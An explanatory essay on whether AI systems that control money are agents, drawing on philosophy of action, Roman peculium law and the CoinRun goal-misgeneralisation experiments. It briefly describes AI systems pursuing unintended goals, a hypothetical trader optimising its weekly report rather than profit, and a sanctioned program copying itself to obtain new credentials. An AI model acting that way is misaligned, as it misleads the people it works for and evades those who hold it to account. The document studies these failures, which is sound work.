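# Are AI systems that hold assets and pursue objectives agents? Tools, agents and participants

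## What an agent is, and what it means to give software money and an objective

In philosophy, an agent is something that acts, rather than something that things merely happen to. Adult humans are the standard example, and many philosophers now include many kinds of animals. Computer scientists use the word more broadly, for almost any program that takes in information and responds to it. The difference mattered little when these programs played chess or steered vacuum cleaners, but it matters more now that some AI systems control money and have instructions to pursue an objective with it, such as running a shop at a profit or multiplying a sum by trading.

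Suppose a woman puts 1,000 dollars into an account, connects an AI program to it, tells the program to increase the sum, and goes on holiday. For two weeks the program reads market news, buys and sells shares, and pays for a subscription to price data. When she comes back, the account holds 1,040 dollars. She may have made the 40 dollars herself, using the program as a builder uses an excavator, or the program may have made it on her behalf. The people who sold the shares have some interest in which it was, since they may want to know whom they dealt with and who is responsible if a rule was broken.

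A program's objective is what someone has told or trained it to achieve, which here is the woman's instruction. Its goal is whatever its behaviour is organised to bring about, which may be different. A program whose objective is to increase a sum of money could turn out to have the goal of making its weekly report look good.

A tool is something that serves the purposes of whoever uses it. By this definition, an agent can also be a tool. A sheepdog, for example, acts, and its work serves the shepherd's purposes. So establishing that the trading program is an agent would not settle whether it is also a tool, or whether it is a participant, meaning a party to dealings with others.

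### Doing something and having something happen

Fire burns a log, ants build a nest, and a person knits a sweater. All three are active in some sense, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, the ants act in a sense in which the fire does not, and a long tradition puts what human beings do intentionally in a further category. Ludwig Wittgenstein posed the best-known form of the problem when he asked what is left if I raise my arm and we subtract the fact that my arm goes up. In *Interrogating artificial agency*, the philosopher Hong Yu Wong draws the same contrast with laboratory examples. A hand may go up to greet someone or because a magnetic pulse has stimulated the brain, and a leg may kick or may jerk when a doctor taps the knee.

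The same contrast seems to apply to the trading program. If the market drops and the account shrinks to 950 dollars, that is something that happened. If the program spends 50 dollars on price data, that looks like something it did. If a server fault sends the same order twice, that again looks like something that happened. Wong compares an output that comes from learning with one that comes from a glitch in the circuit, and warns that being able to tell them apart does not show that the learned output is activity in any substantial sense. We can make the same distinction for a thermostat, which can switch on the heating because the room is cold or because of a short circuit.

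Wong argues that we have to ask whether a system can act at all before we ask whether a given piece of its behaviour is an action, because nothing a system does is an action if the system is not an agent. Philosophers of action have mostly skipped the first question because they studied healthy adults, whose agency nobody doubted.

To decide whether a system is an agent, some researchers look at its architecture, the inner organisation that makes action possible, and others look at its behaviour. Wong finds each insufficient alone. A list of required inner parts, based on human beings or animals with nervous systems, may exclude agents that are built differently. Judging by behaviour risks including things that are not agents, because people attribute agency far too readily. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people attributed it even to moving geometric figures.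 Profit is weak evidence for the same reason, since a program that bought shares at random in a rising market could also have ended up with 1,040 dollars.

### Minimal, intentional and self-governing agency

Philosophers ask for more or less before they call something an agent, and three notions cover most of the range.

A system has minimal agency when it pursues a goal and adjusts its behaviour as circumstances change. On many accounts, a bacterium that swims away from a harmful substance qualifies, whether or not it has thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes this as a challenge to the traditional view, since some beings seem to act without any inner representations of the world.

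Intentional agency is acting for a reason. On the standard view, the reason consists of a desire and a belief that together make sense of the behaviour, and the causal theory of action adds that they must also cause it. The trading program would sell a share intentionally if it wanted more dollars, believed that the price was about to fall, and sold because of that desire and belief. Whether software can have such states is disputed. Donald Davidson, who did most to establish the causal theory, thought that only creatures with language could have them, which ruled out animals. Language models are an awkward case for his condition because they are skilled with language but lack most of what makes animals look like agents.

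Self-governing agency requires reflection on one's reasons. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other agents in caring about their own motives, wanting to have some desires and to be rid of others. Michael Bratman emphasized policies, which are standing commitments about which desires to treat as reasons. A person can re-examine and revise these policies. A human trader governs herself in this sense when she notices her taste for risky bets and resolves never to trade on it. Alfred Mele has defended the standard theory against the charge that it leaves out this kind of self-government. He replies that the theory explains what it is to act intentionally, and that someone who acts on a motive she disowns still acts.

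Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, proposed nearly the same levels of agency at a symposium on AI agency in May 2026: minimal, intentional and rational, as Facal reports in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (2026). Sebo advised against asking whether AI systems are "really" agents when the moral questions depend on particular capacities. He also warned against holding AI to a stricter standard than people, since people's aims owe much to biology and upbringing.

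The sceptics also disagree with one another, and their objections apply at different levels of the ladder. At the same event, Anandi Hattiangadi argued that language models are not agents because they have no beliefs, desires or intentions, which is an objection to intentional agency. Xabier Barandiaran's objection applies lower down. He argued that an agent must keep itself in existence through its dealings with its surroundings, so that some outcomes matter to it, and that current AI does not do this. Someone could accept Hattiangadi's argument and still call the trading program a minimal agent, but Barandiaran's argument would rule out even that.

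### Five dimensions of agency

Three levels are too few to show how, say, a trading program that can pay bills but not explain itself differs from a chatbot that talks well but can do nothing else. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung instead gives each system a profile, rating it separately on five dimensions from minimal to high.

| Dimension | Minimal level | High level |
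|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | The system seeks out or maintains certain states in many situations, despite disturbances | It compares actions by what each would bring about and how valuable that result is |
| Autonomy | It starts its own behaviour, without a prompt or a switch | It relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge, and can form goals that its designer did not intend |
| Efficacy | It controls some environment, perhaps a virtual one, while a human supervises and corrects | It acts on the physical world successfully, with no human help or monitoring |
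| Planning | It has learned to do things because they make a later result possible | It makes and follows coherent plans over long periods |
| Intentionality | It has beliefs that it can combine with different aims and correct in the light of evidence | It reflects on its reasons as reasons, and endorses or rejects them |

Goal-directedness is the basis of agency, and Dung's test for it is easy to pass. A system has a goal if attributing that goal to it helps to predict, understand or control its behaviour. The test borrows from Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires. A chess program passes, but a pocket calculator fails because it doesn't keep seeking out any state, and saying that it "wants" the right sum adds nothing.

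At the high level, which psychologists call goal-directed control, a system works out the expected value of each action *a*. This is the sum over possible outcomes *s* of P(*s* | *a*) × V(*s*), where P is the probability of the outcome given the action and V is its value. If buying a share brings a 60 per cent chance of gaining 20 dollars and a 40 per cent chance of losing 10, its expected value is 12 − 4 = 8 dollars, so buying is better than doing nothing. Under habitual control, the system doesn't store these separate probabilities and values, and has learned only that buying in this sort of situation tends to go well.

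Calculating from outcomes and acting from habit can look identical until the value of an outcome changes. Experimenters test for the difference in animals by training a rat to press a lever for food, making the food unattractive, and watching whether the rat keeps pressing. One could try the same on the trading program by telling it that profits from tobacco shares no longer count. It should stop buying the shares at once if it calculates from outcomes, but if it runs on habit, it will keep buying them until new experience changes the habit.

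Dung's definition of efficacy is hard to apply to money. Its high level refers to the physical world, and a payment is a change in a record that can have physical effects, since 1,000 dollars will get a piano moved. So it can't be quite right to class a trading program with a character in a video game just because payments are changes in a record. The other half of the definition, how far the system needs a human in the control loop, is easier to apply. A system that makes payments without anyone's approval doesn't need a human in the loop for them, regardless of their later effects.

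Planning counts only if the system has learned how means lead to ends, so hard-wired sequences do not qualify. Systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts to rewards, usually reach the minimal level, because the training favours a larger total reward over a larger immediate one.

Intentionality is the most demanding and least settled dimension. Dung thinks that beliefs and the ability to reflect on one's reasons are together enough for acting for reasons, but does not think beliefs alone are. Whether anything less than this combination would be enough is an open question. Dung also assumes that a system could act for reasons without conscious experience, but acknowledges that this assumption is controversial.

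The profile doesn't combine the five dimensions into a total score. One system has more agency overall than another only if it is at least equal on all five and higher on at least one. Otherwise, we can compare them only on a specific dimension. For example, a person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, scores very low on efficacy and high on everything else, so it would make little sense to ask whether they have more or less agency overall than a cat.

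### Degrees or a threshold

Some philosophers welcome this approach and others think it misses the point. Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, argue that agency comes in degrees. They reject what they call the threshold model, in which a single set of conditions separates agents from everything else. Philosophers usually base these conditions on adult humans, and then have trouble classifying infants, dolphins and bonobos. Kenneth Himma, for instance, holds that agency requires mental states and that mental states require consciousness, which rules out nearly all machines before anyone has looked at what they do.

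The practical argument is about blame. If a car crashes while its autopilot is on, an investigator must separate what the driver decided from what the software did to divide responsibility between the driver and the developers. That is harder under a theory that allows for only one agent at the scene. Symons and Abumusab also want to distinguish kinds of agency. An autopilot may handle a motorway better than any human but fail badly when an ambulance has to squeeze through a narrow street, where drivers in Lisbon and San Francisco respond differently. A trading program might likewise have considerable agency in a share market and none elsewhere.

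Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) reply directly in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*. They agree that human beings make a poor template, but want to keep a threshold because they see a difference in category between an agent and a system with some agent-like qualities. They argue that we treat the two differently. We rely on machines and check their output, but we could trust an agent that was also rational and moral like us, and leave it "to its own devices". Choosing between these two policies requires a yes-or-no answer about whether a system is such an agent.

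Their threshold grows out of an idea that Maud van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, takes from the philosopher Helen Steward. On this view, an agent is something that things can be "up to". A cat has to eat, but when and how fast it eats, and which route it takes to the bowl, are up to the cat. What an agent can settle depends on its kind, its surroundings and its history, so those who know it can anticipate what it will do but never quite predict it. The appeal of this narrower concept is clear beside the definition by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, which, as they acknowledged, counted both a man called Jan and an earthquake as agents. Van Lier asks what the word still explains when it is used so broadly.

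This criterion is hard to apply. Language models choose their words partly at random, from learned probabilities, and van Lier concedes that this may or may not amount to the required mixture of pattern and surprise. Van Lier also says that laboratories that design and run their own experiments could be described as either autonomous or highly automated, and does not choose between the two. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil did conclude in 2024 that the language models of the time were not yet agents. They added that combining such a model with an architecture that has memory, and with modules that let it operate laboratory equipment and other software, might produce one. Developers have since made memory and tools standard, so that conclusion needs to be reassessed before it is applied to current systems.

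Wong, who takes neither side, insists that whether a system is an agent is a real question and should be answered first. But Wong sets no threshold for agency, and asks for evidence about both architecture and behaviour before anyone answers.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Dung's account also has a minimum threshold: a system without minimal goal-directedness is not an agent, even if it is a robot that moves around unaided by choosing its movements at random. The weakness of any such profile is its choice of dimensions. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) lists seven, including representation and learning, and has no separate heading for efficacy. Dung defends the five as useful, which is fair, but a list that is useful for one purpose may be poor for another. Degrees are plainly better for describing a system, but deciding what to let it do requires a cut-off,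 which can be set on whichever dimension the decision concerns. The woman with the 1,000 dollars needs to know how well the program plans and how much it can do unsupervised, but not how capable it is of self-reflection.

### What agency leaves open

Moral agency, moral status and legal personhood are easy to confuse with agency. Moral agency is the capacity to act for moral reasons, and people usually blame only those who have it. In van Lier's example, we hold a twelve-year-old responsible for writing on the wall, but not a cat for scratching the couch. Moral status means mattering morally for one's own sake. On the dominant view it depends on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experience, though some philosophers now think that certain forms of agency would be enough. A legal person is whatever the law treats as able to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

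An entity can have some of these without the others. A newborn baby has moral status and is a legal person long before it can act on moral reasons. A cat acts and has moral status but cannot own anything. A company can own a great deal, but hardly anyone thinks the company matters for its own sake.

"Participant" also has several senses. A market participant buys and sells, which is an easy standard to meet because an exchange matches orders regardless of what kind of thing sent them. An accountable participant is one that others can ask for an explanation, expect an apology from, and require to do better. The philosopher P. F. Strawson called the attitude behind such demands the participant stance, and contrasted it with the objective stance, in which we treat something as a thing to be managed or avoided. Alexis Morin-Martel argued at the 2026 symposium that convincing chatbots may lead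 people to withdraw the participant stance from one another, because they can no longer be sure they are dealing with a person. A legal party has rights and duties in law, so a contract binds it and a court can enforce the contract against it.

A purchasing clerk shows how these can be separate. She deals in the market, and suppliers can reproach her if she misleads them, but the contracts she signs bind her employer. The employer is her principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf she acts. The trading program is plainly in the market in some sense, but the woman on holiday is the party to its trades. It is much less clear whether anyone can hold the program itself to account, since it will certainly reply to a complaint but may not change anything as a result.

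### How a language-model agent works

Software traded shares and processed payments long before language models existed, and much of it still runs on other kinds of algorithm. The program in the invented case is a newer kind, a language-model agent. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, piece by piece. Dung finds that a bare chatbot lacks efficacy because it only produces text, and lacks autonomy because it stays idle until someone types. To make an agent, developers put the model inside an ordinary program that runs it repeatedly and carries out some of what it writes. One round for the 1,000-dollar trader might go like this.

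1. The surrounding program assembles a prompt. It contains the objective, any rules, the current balance, and a list of tools, which are pieces of software that the model may call on, such as one that looks up prices and one that places orders.
2. The model processes the prompt and produces text. This may include some reasoning about what to do next, and then a tool call, a short passage in a fixed format that names a tool and fills in the details: buy two shares, at no more than 40 dollars each.
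3. The surrounding program reads the tool call, checks that the rules allow it, and sends the order to the broker. The model has no contact with the market except through this step.
4. The result comes back as text. The order went through at 39.80 dollars a share, and 920.40 dollars remain in cash.
5. The surrounding program adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. The loop continues until the model produces a final message instead of a tool call, or until the program reaches a limit on time or cost.

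Running the model does not normally change the network, and the prompt can hold only a limited amount of text, so the agent's memory is kept as notes in a file or database, and the agent reads the relevant ones back in later. If the notes don't record that the agent bought the two shares to hedge another holding, it may sell them in next week's run without taking the hedge into account. Dung makes the general point that a chatbot cannot plan over long periods if it cannot carry knowledge from one conversation into the next.

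Each added part moves the system along one of Dung's dimensions. Tools give it efficacy, and notes extend its planning, as does the reinforcement learning on long tasks that developers now commonly use. Autonomy is harder to judge, because a timer that starts the loop every morning frees the system from waiting for a prompt, but somebody set the timer. Chai and Railton observe that people still specify the end goals of most such agents, while the agents work out sub-goals and plans. In one of their examples, an agent asked to get a cinema ticket looks up showings and reviews, considers what the user tends to like, and buys the ticket.

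The candidate for agency is therefore the whole system of model, loop, tools and notes. The model may be serving a million other users at the same time, none of whom has anything to do with the 1,000 dollars. If the developer replaces the model with a newer one but keeps the notes and the account, it is not obvious whether the old trader has improved or a new one has taken its place.

### How a wallet works, and why control is not ownership

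A program can get access to money in two main ways. It can use a password or card number for an ordinary bank or brokerage account, which the institution opens in the name of a person or company. Or it can use a wallet, which consists of software and a secret key that let whoever controls them move digital money.

A cryptocurrency wallet holds a secret key rather than money. The money exists as entries in a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly and that lists how much belongs to each address. The key is a number too large to guess, and the software derives the address from it. To pay someone, the software writes a message giving the recipient and the amount, and uses the key to compute a digital signature for it. The computers that maintain the ledger can verify, without seeing the key, that only someone who has it could have produced that signature. If the signature is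 valid and the balance is sufficient, they record the payment, and as a rule nobody can reverse it. They do not check whether the signer is a human being, a thief or a trading program.

Control of the money then depends on who holds the key. The developer may store it on the server where the agent runs, in which case anyone who administers the server can usually copy it and also control the "agent's own" wallet. A specialist company may instead keep the key and sign payments at the agent's request, and it can refuse. Some wallets need several keys, for example any two out of three, so that the agent can propose a payment but a person must co-sign it. The agent controls the money alone only if its software has the sole copy of the key and no person can get into the machine.

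Spending limits are layered in the same way, and their strength depends on where they are set. An instruction in the prompt, such as "never spend more than 50 dollars a day", is the weakest kind, because the model can still produce a tool call for 500. A check in the surrounding program will block that call, but anyone who can edit the program can remove the check. The strictest limits are set on the ledger itself, in a smart contract, which is a small program that the ledger's computers run. If the contract caps the agent's key at 50 dollars a day, the cap also applies to a thief who steals the key, who would need twenty days to empty a wallet of 1,000 dollars. The cap doesn't stop the agent from wasting 50 dollars every day.

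The agent controls the money but does not own it. Having the key gives it the practical ability to move the money, whereas ownership is a right that can be enforced against others in court and that only a legal person can have. People often have one without the other too. A thief with a copied key controls money that belongs to someone else, and an owner who has lost the only key still owns money that nobody can move. The law ordinarily treats a program as a thing that people own or license, so the 1,000 dollars still belong to the woman who put them there. If she dies on her holiday, the money passes to her heirs, even if the program has the only key and keeps trading.

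## Enslaved traders in Roman law: holding assets without the right to own them

People controlled money they did not own long before software existed. In ancient Rome, enslaved people ran shops, banks, ships and farms, often with little supervision, but they could not own anything. Many had a *peculium*, a fund that the master let them manage but still legally owned.

### What the holder of a peculium could do

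Much of what we know about the rules comes from the Digest, a collection of extracts from Roman jurists that the emperor Justinian issued in 533. In S. P. Scott's English translation, *The Digest or Pandects* (1932), the jurist Ulpian repeats earlier writers' definition of a peculium as what a slave has apart from the master's accounts and with the master's permission, minus whatever the slave owes the master.

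Almost anything could go into the fund, including cash, land, merchandise, debts owed by customers, and other enslaved people, who might have small funds of their own. The holder could buy stock with it, sell goods from it and lend from it. To trade without asking the master about each deal, he needed an explicit grant of "free administration", a standing permission to do business within the fund.

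The master created the fund by setting property aside, and a slave could not create one just by keeping a separate ledger. The master could also enlarge the fund, shrink it or take it all back.

### Who paid when a deal went wrong

Originally, a supplier who sold on credit to an enslaved shopkeeper could sue neither the shopkeeper, who had no legal standing, nor the master, who had not made the contract. Yet the master could collect whatever customers owed the shop. *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence* (Heine and Quintavalla, 2023) describes how this became a serious problem after the second century BC. Conquest had brought many more enslaved people into Roman households, masters were delegating more business to them, and outsiders grew reluctant to deal with them. The praetors, the magistrates in charge of litigation, responded over time by introducing six kinds of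 lawsuit against the master.

The *actio de peculio* let a creditor recover from the master up to the value of the fund, which the court measured at judgment after subtracting what the slave owed the master. The master was liable even if he had forbidden the deal. The jurist Paulus discusses a shop notice that forbids all business with "my slave Januarius". The notice protected the master from full liability for a manager's contracts, but creditors could still claim up to the value of the fund.

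A master who heard that a lawsuit was coming might want to empty the fund first. Ulpian held that anything the master removed in bad faith still counted as part of the fund. If the master sold or freed the enslaved holder, creditors had a year to sue.

Other actions made a master liable in full for a contract if he had ordered the deal, or if he had put the slave in charge of a shop or a ship and the contract fell within the scope of that appointment. A master who knew that the slave was trading with the fund could lose his right to deduct his own claims first, and then had to share the trading stock with the other creditors in proportion to what each was owed. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on liability for AI, describes the master's liability as depending on how far he had authorised the business.

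Suppose a slave called Stichus, a name the jurists often used in their examples, has a fund of 100 aurei (gold coins), all invested in a clothing shop. He owes his master 30. He buys cloth from a merchant for 90 on credit, and a fire destroys it before he can sell any, leaving the original stock, worth 100. How much the merchant can recover depends on what the master did.

| What the master did | How the court reaches the sum | The merchant receives |
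|---|---|---|
| Gave Stichus the fund, but did not know he was trading with it | 100 − 30 | 70 aurei |
| Knew that Stichus was trading with the fund | 100 shared between debts of 90 and 30 | 75 aurei |
| Put Stichus in charge of the shop, or ordered the purchase | The whole debt | 90 aurei |

Before the praetors stepped in, the merchant would have had no claim against the master. With a claim on the fund, he may still end up 20 aurei short, but he can sue again if the fund grows.

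Creditors could also sue the master for whatever had benefited him. In an example from the *Digest*, a slave who owes his master 30 aurei borrows 40 and spends them on the master's other slaves. The lender can recover 10 on this ground, because the first 30 only cancelled the slave's own debt.

Stichus himself never has to pay. Ulpian wrote that "a slave cannot owe anything" and that when people speak of a slave's debts, they are describing a fact rather than a legal obligation.

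### Aristotle's living tool

Aristotle described the slave as a living tool in *Politics*, which he wrote about Greek households in the fourth century BC, well before the Roman jurists. He compared the slave to a ship's lookout, whom the pilot uses as a living tool just as he uses the rudder as a lifeless one. He called the slave a living possession that helps the master to live his life, and said masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. Elsewhere he called a tool "a sort of inanimate slave". He knew that some of his contemporaries thought slavery existed only by law and was unjust, but he replied that some people are slaves by nature because they have "no deliberative faculty at all", although they share in reason enough to follow it in others.

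His description of the slave as an instrument does not rule out agency. The lookout, like the sheepdog, serves someone else, but he still acts when he watches the water, decides whether a dark patch is a rock, and shouts.

The claim about deliberation is false, since Roman commerce depended on slaves' judgment. A master who put a slave in charge of a shop relied on him to judge which cloth would sell and which customers deserved credit. The jurists also made the master's liability depend on the slave's reasons. When a slave guaranteed someone else's debt, the master was liable only if the slave had done it in the course of managing the fund. The jurist Julian considers a slave who has permission to buy another slave for eight aurei, pays ten, and writes to his master that the price was eight. We can explain the letter only by supposing that the buyer wanted to hide the extra cost and believed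 his master would accept the lower figure. Acting on such a desire and belief is intentional agency on the standard view.

Enslaved managers also had aims their masters had not given them. It became common for them to buy their freedom with money from the fund, as the technology lawyer Andrew Katz notes in *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (2008).

According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), Roman lawyers counted every human being as *homo*, a being with a will, but they also counted slaves as *res*, things that people owned. Pelloso (2018), in *Serviles personae in Roman Law*, finds both ideas in the law of sale and agency, which treated slaves sometimes as mere objects and sometimes as real individuals.

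A system's legal classification as property is no evidence that it isn't an agent. Paulus discusses what he presents as a real case, in which a man was managing a child's property as a free man when it emerged that he was legally a slave. The ruling affected what he could own and whom the child could sue, but he had still acted as the child's guardian. The law does sometimes follow people's abilities, as when it stops young children from making contracts. In those cases the ability itself is the evidence of agency, and we can look for it directly.

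In Roman law, the person who owned assets could be different from the person who managed them. A small child or a man who had lost his mind could own a peculium, a fund that a slave managed, and creditors could sue over it. Free adults could also manage a fund they did not own. A son remained in his father's legal power while the father lived, so even a son who was a town magistrate might have only a peculium.

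### Does managing assets show agency?

Stichus was an agent who managed assets, but the assets may not be what made him an agent. We can test this by considering a fund without someone like Stichus to manage it.

Suppose a grandmother leaves 100,000 dollars in trust for her grandson. A bank, as trustee, legally owns the money and must use it for his benefit. She instructs the bank to keep everything in a single share fund and, on the first of each month, to sell enough to pay him 500 dollars. The bank's computer does this for fifteen years without anyone checking it. It sells investments and makes payments, which is much of what Stichus did. But if the grandson wins a lottery or the fund starts to collapse, the computer will keep sending 500 dollars a month until the money runs out. It does not adjust its behaviour to bring about a result, so it lacks even minimal agency.

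Suppose she had instead told the computer to hold 60 per cent shares and 40 per cent bonds, and to restore that balance every January. If the shares rise from 60,000 to 72,000 dollars while the bonds stay at 40,000, the computer sells 4,800 dollars' worth of shares and buys bonds, which brings the shares back to 60 per cent of the 112,000 total. It now maintains a state despite disturbances, as a thermostat does, and might count as slightly goal-directed under a generous theory. The amount of money and its legal owner are the same as before, so the case for agency is slightly stronger only because the new rule responds to circumstances.

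One could reasonably say that the grandmother managed the fund in advance by writing the rule, and that the computer doesn't really manage it. If managing means exercising judgement, we have to find out whether a system exercises judgement before we can say that it manages anything, and we can't find that out just from seeing money move through its account.

Money makes a system more effective, in Dung's sense of being able to change its surroundings. It can also give us better evidence of agency, because a long record of trades shows how the trader responded when prices moved or a supplier failed. The good evidence that Stichus was an agent came from what he did with his fund, and hardly any came from his having one. The same is true of the trading program with 1,000 dollars. Its access to the account doesn't make it an agent, but it could be one even though the money belongs to the woman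 on holiday.

### The digital peculium

Several lawyers have proposed a version of the peculium for software. They face a problem close to the Roman one, since a program can make contracts its owner has never seen, but nobody can usefully sue the program. If the owner is liable without limit, a single fault could ruin her. Katz imagines a program that starts vastly overpaying because of a programming error. If she isn't liable at all, sellers have good reason to refuse to deal with her program. A fund of known size divides the risk between the owner and the sellers.

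Katz's scheme relies on a register that would record each program's owner, the size of its fund, and the claims that might still arise from earlier deals. An insurer or another financial institution would back the fund, and the other party to a deal could verify the program's identity. The owner of a registered program would be liable only up to the value of the fund, with likely exceptions for fraud and for dangerous goods that cause injury. The owner of an unregistered program would probably be liable for everything it did. The register would address a problem Katz finds in the Roman arrangement, where a merchant could not easily know how much a fund contained or how many other people had claims on it.

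In *Killers, Fridges, and Slaves* (2011), the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo compared robots with Roman slaves, as autonomous agents that the law treats as things. Pagallo's term "digital peculium" has become the usual name for the idea. Takashi Izumo took it up in 2018 as an alternative to making robots legal persons, which seemed premature, and compared it with possible rules for driverless taxis. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a modern version that resembles an escrow account, with compulsory capital or insurance to cover the damage an AI agent might cause. It also points out that a program under sanctions could copy itself and obtain new credentials, a problem Roman creditors did not have. A fund that covers only one registered copy would do little to solve this problem.

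Heine and Quintavalla think that these proposals focus too much on one of the six Roman actions. They recommend several liability rules side by side, suited to different kinds of business. The woman with the trading program connected it to the account and told it to trade, so she seems more like the master who put Stichus in charge of the shop, and who owed the full 90 aurei, than like one who merely tolerated a fund. A cap on her liability may still be good policy, but the Roman comparison doesn't establish that she should have one.

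### What the comparison leaves out

The main objection is moral. Enslaved Romans had interests and lives of their own, and their owners wronged them. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) warns that equating AI with oppressed human beings risks trivialising what the struggle for human rights achieved, and overlooks the difference between sentience and its simulation. Putting a trading program in Stichus's place may suggest that it suffers as he did, or that what happened to him was mainly a problem of contract law.

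Heine and Quintavalla reply that they borrow only the way of allocating risk. They state that slaves were thinking, sentient people and that AI systems are not. The Roman sources support them on one point. The same legal action applied, with some differences, to the funds of free sons, so a rule that limits liability to a separate fund doesn't depend on anyone being a slave. Borrowing the rule also leaves open whether any software could have moral status, since a liability rule is not evidence about that.

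The reply works less well for the rest of the Roman system. A cap protects the owner by leaving some losses with other people, and Chesterman fears that developers would use similar devices to disclaim responsibility for what they had built. One safeguard against careless trading in Rome was that the manager might be saving to buy his freedom and would lose his chance if he wasted the fund. Katz found it hard to see how such an incentive could apply to the software of 2008. If it can't, the owner or the insurer needs enough at stake to keep the program from trading carelessly.

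## A game-playing program that learned a goal nobody set

Enslaved managers in Rome saved to buy their freedom, an aim their masters had not given them. A program can also end up pursuing a goal its makers never set, although this happens in a much simpler way. The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin.

### The coin at the end of the level

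Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play the game by reinforcement learning. The network took in the pixels on the screen and chose the moves. Its only reward was a reward of 10 for touching the coin. The layout varied from level to level, so the network could not succeed by memorising a route. But the figure always started on the left, and the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall.

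Once the program played well, the researchers put the coin in random, reachable places. The program still handled enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Its objective was to get the coin, because the reward trained it to do that, but its goal turned out to be moving right. In the training levels the same moves achieved both, so the program earned the same reward whichever it pursued, and moving right was apparently easier to learn.

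The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. They distinguish it from the more familiar failure in which a program in new surroundings gets stuck or does nothing sensible. They consider goal misgeneralisation more dangerous, because a program that stays competent can use its skill to pursue the wrong goal.

How often the program got the coin is a poor guide to the goal it learned, because a figure running through a level will often hit a coin that is in its path. In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained program got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a baseline program got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained program may have got it more often only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

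Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the program's goal was to move right or to reach the end wall. They made the wall permeable, and all 114 times the figure reached it, it ran through and kept going. This kind of training also uses a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest when the figure was at the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The program had therefore learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, but neither had learned to value the coin.

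When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the program became much more likely to go for it. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the program to find coins anywhere. A little variety in training can do much to solve the problem, but the trainer has to know which feature to vary. A trading program trained only on years of rising prices might learn the goal of holding shares, and its trainer would not find out until prices fell.

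In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the program earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key helped it earn more rewards. The researchers then supplied twice as many keys as chests. Half of the keys were now useless, but the program still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests, as if keys were valuable in themselves.

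### Predicting a system by its goal

We need a test for having a goal before we can say that the program had the goal of moving right. On the most influential test, Dennett's intentional stance, a system has a goal if assuming that it has one helps us predict what it does. Dung's test relies on Dennett's.

Dennett contrasted the intentional stance with two others, which *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) summarises. We take the physical stance when we predict a system's behaviour from its physical properties, and the design stance when we predict it from what we know about its design and purpose. The intentional stance is by far the easiest way to predict a strong chess program, since almost nobody could trace its calculations, but anyone who knows chess can expect it to take an undefended queen.

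In CoinRun, we can predict where the character will go in levels we have never seen if we assume that the program's goal is to move right. If we assume that its goal is to reach the coin, our predictions are equally good until someone moves the coin.

The usual objection is that a thermostat passes too. We can predict it correctly every time by saying that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees, believes the room is colder, and therefore turns on the heating. Abel and colleagues give more extreme examples. A broken thermostat that always gives the same setting could have the goal of giving that setting, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill.

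Someone who follows Dennett can treat the rock like the pocket calculator, since we can already predict its path from gravity, and saying that it wants to roll downhill adds nothing. We can state a thermostat's whole rule in a sentence, so saying that it has a desire adds hardly anything either. But we need the goal to predict what a chess program or a CoinRun player will do.

The problem with this reply is that if having a goal depends on the goal being useful to a predictor, it seems to depend partly on how clever the predictor is. Someone who could calculate every step inside the CoinRun network could predict its behavior without referring to its goal, and the same would be true of someone who could calculate every step inside a human brain.

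### Changing what the actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, look for a test that depends less on the observer. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects. Their example of something that fails this test is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. It stops the water as well as a valve would, but it would be the same rock if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit passes, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

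The paper's main example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. When the mouse tries to move to one square, it gets there 75 per cent of the time and slips to the other 25 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.30.

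Now suppose the ice changes, so that the mouse slips the wrong way 75 per cent of the time. If the mouse tries to go right, it now gets the cheese with a probability of 0.30, so it should try to go left to end up on the right. If it switches after having time to learn about the new ice, it was going right because of where that took it. If it never switches, it may only have been lucky. We can't tell which is true by watching the mouse on the old ice, so applying the definition requires an experiment.

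A thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold, making the room colder. The designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this result useful because it shows that simple systems owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them.

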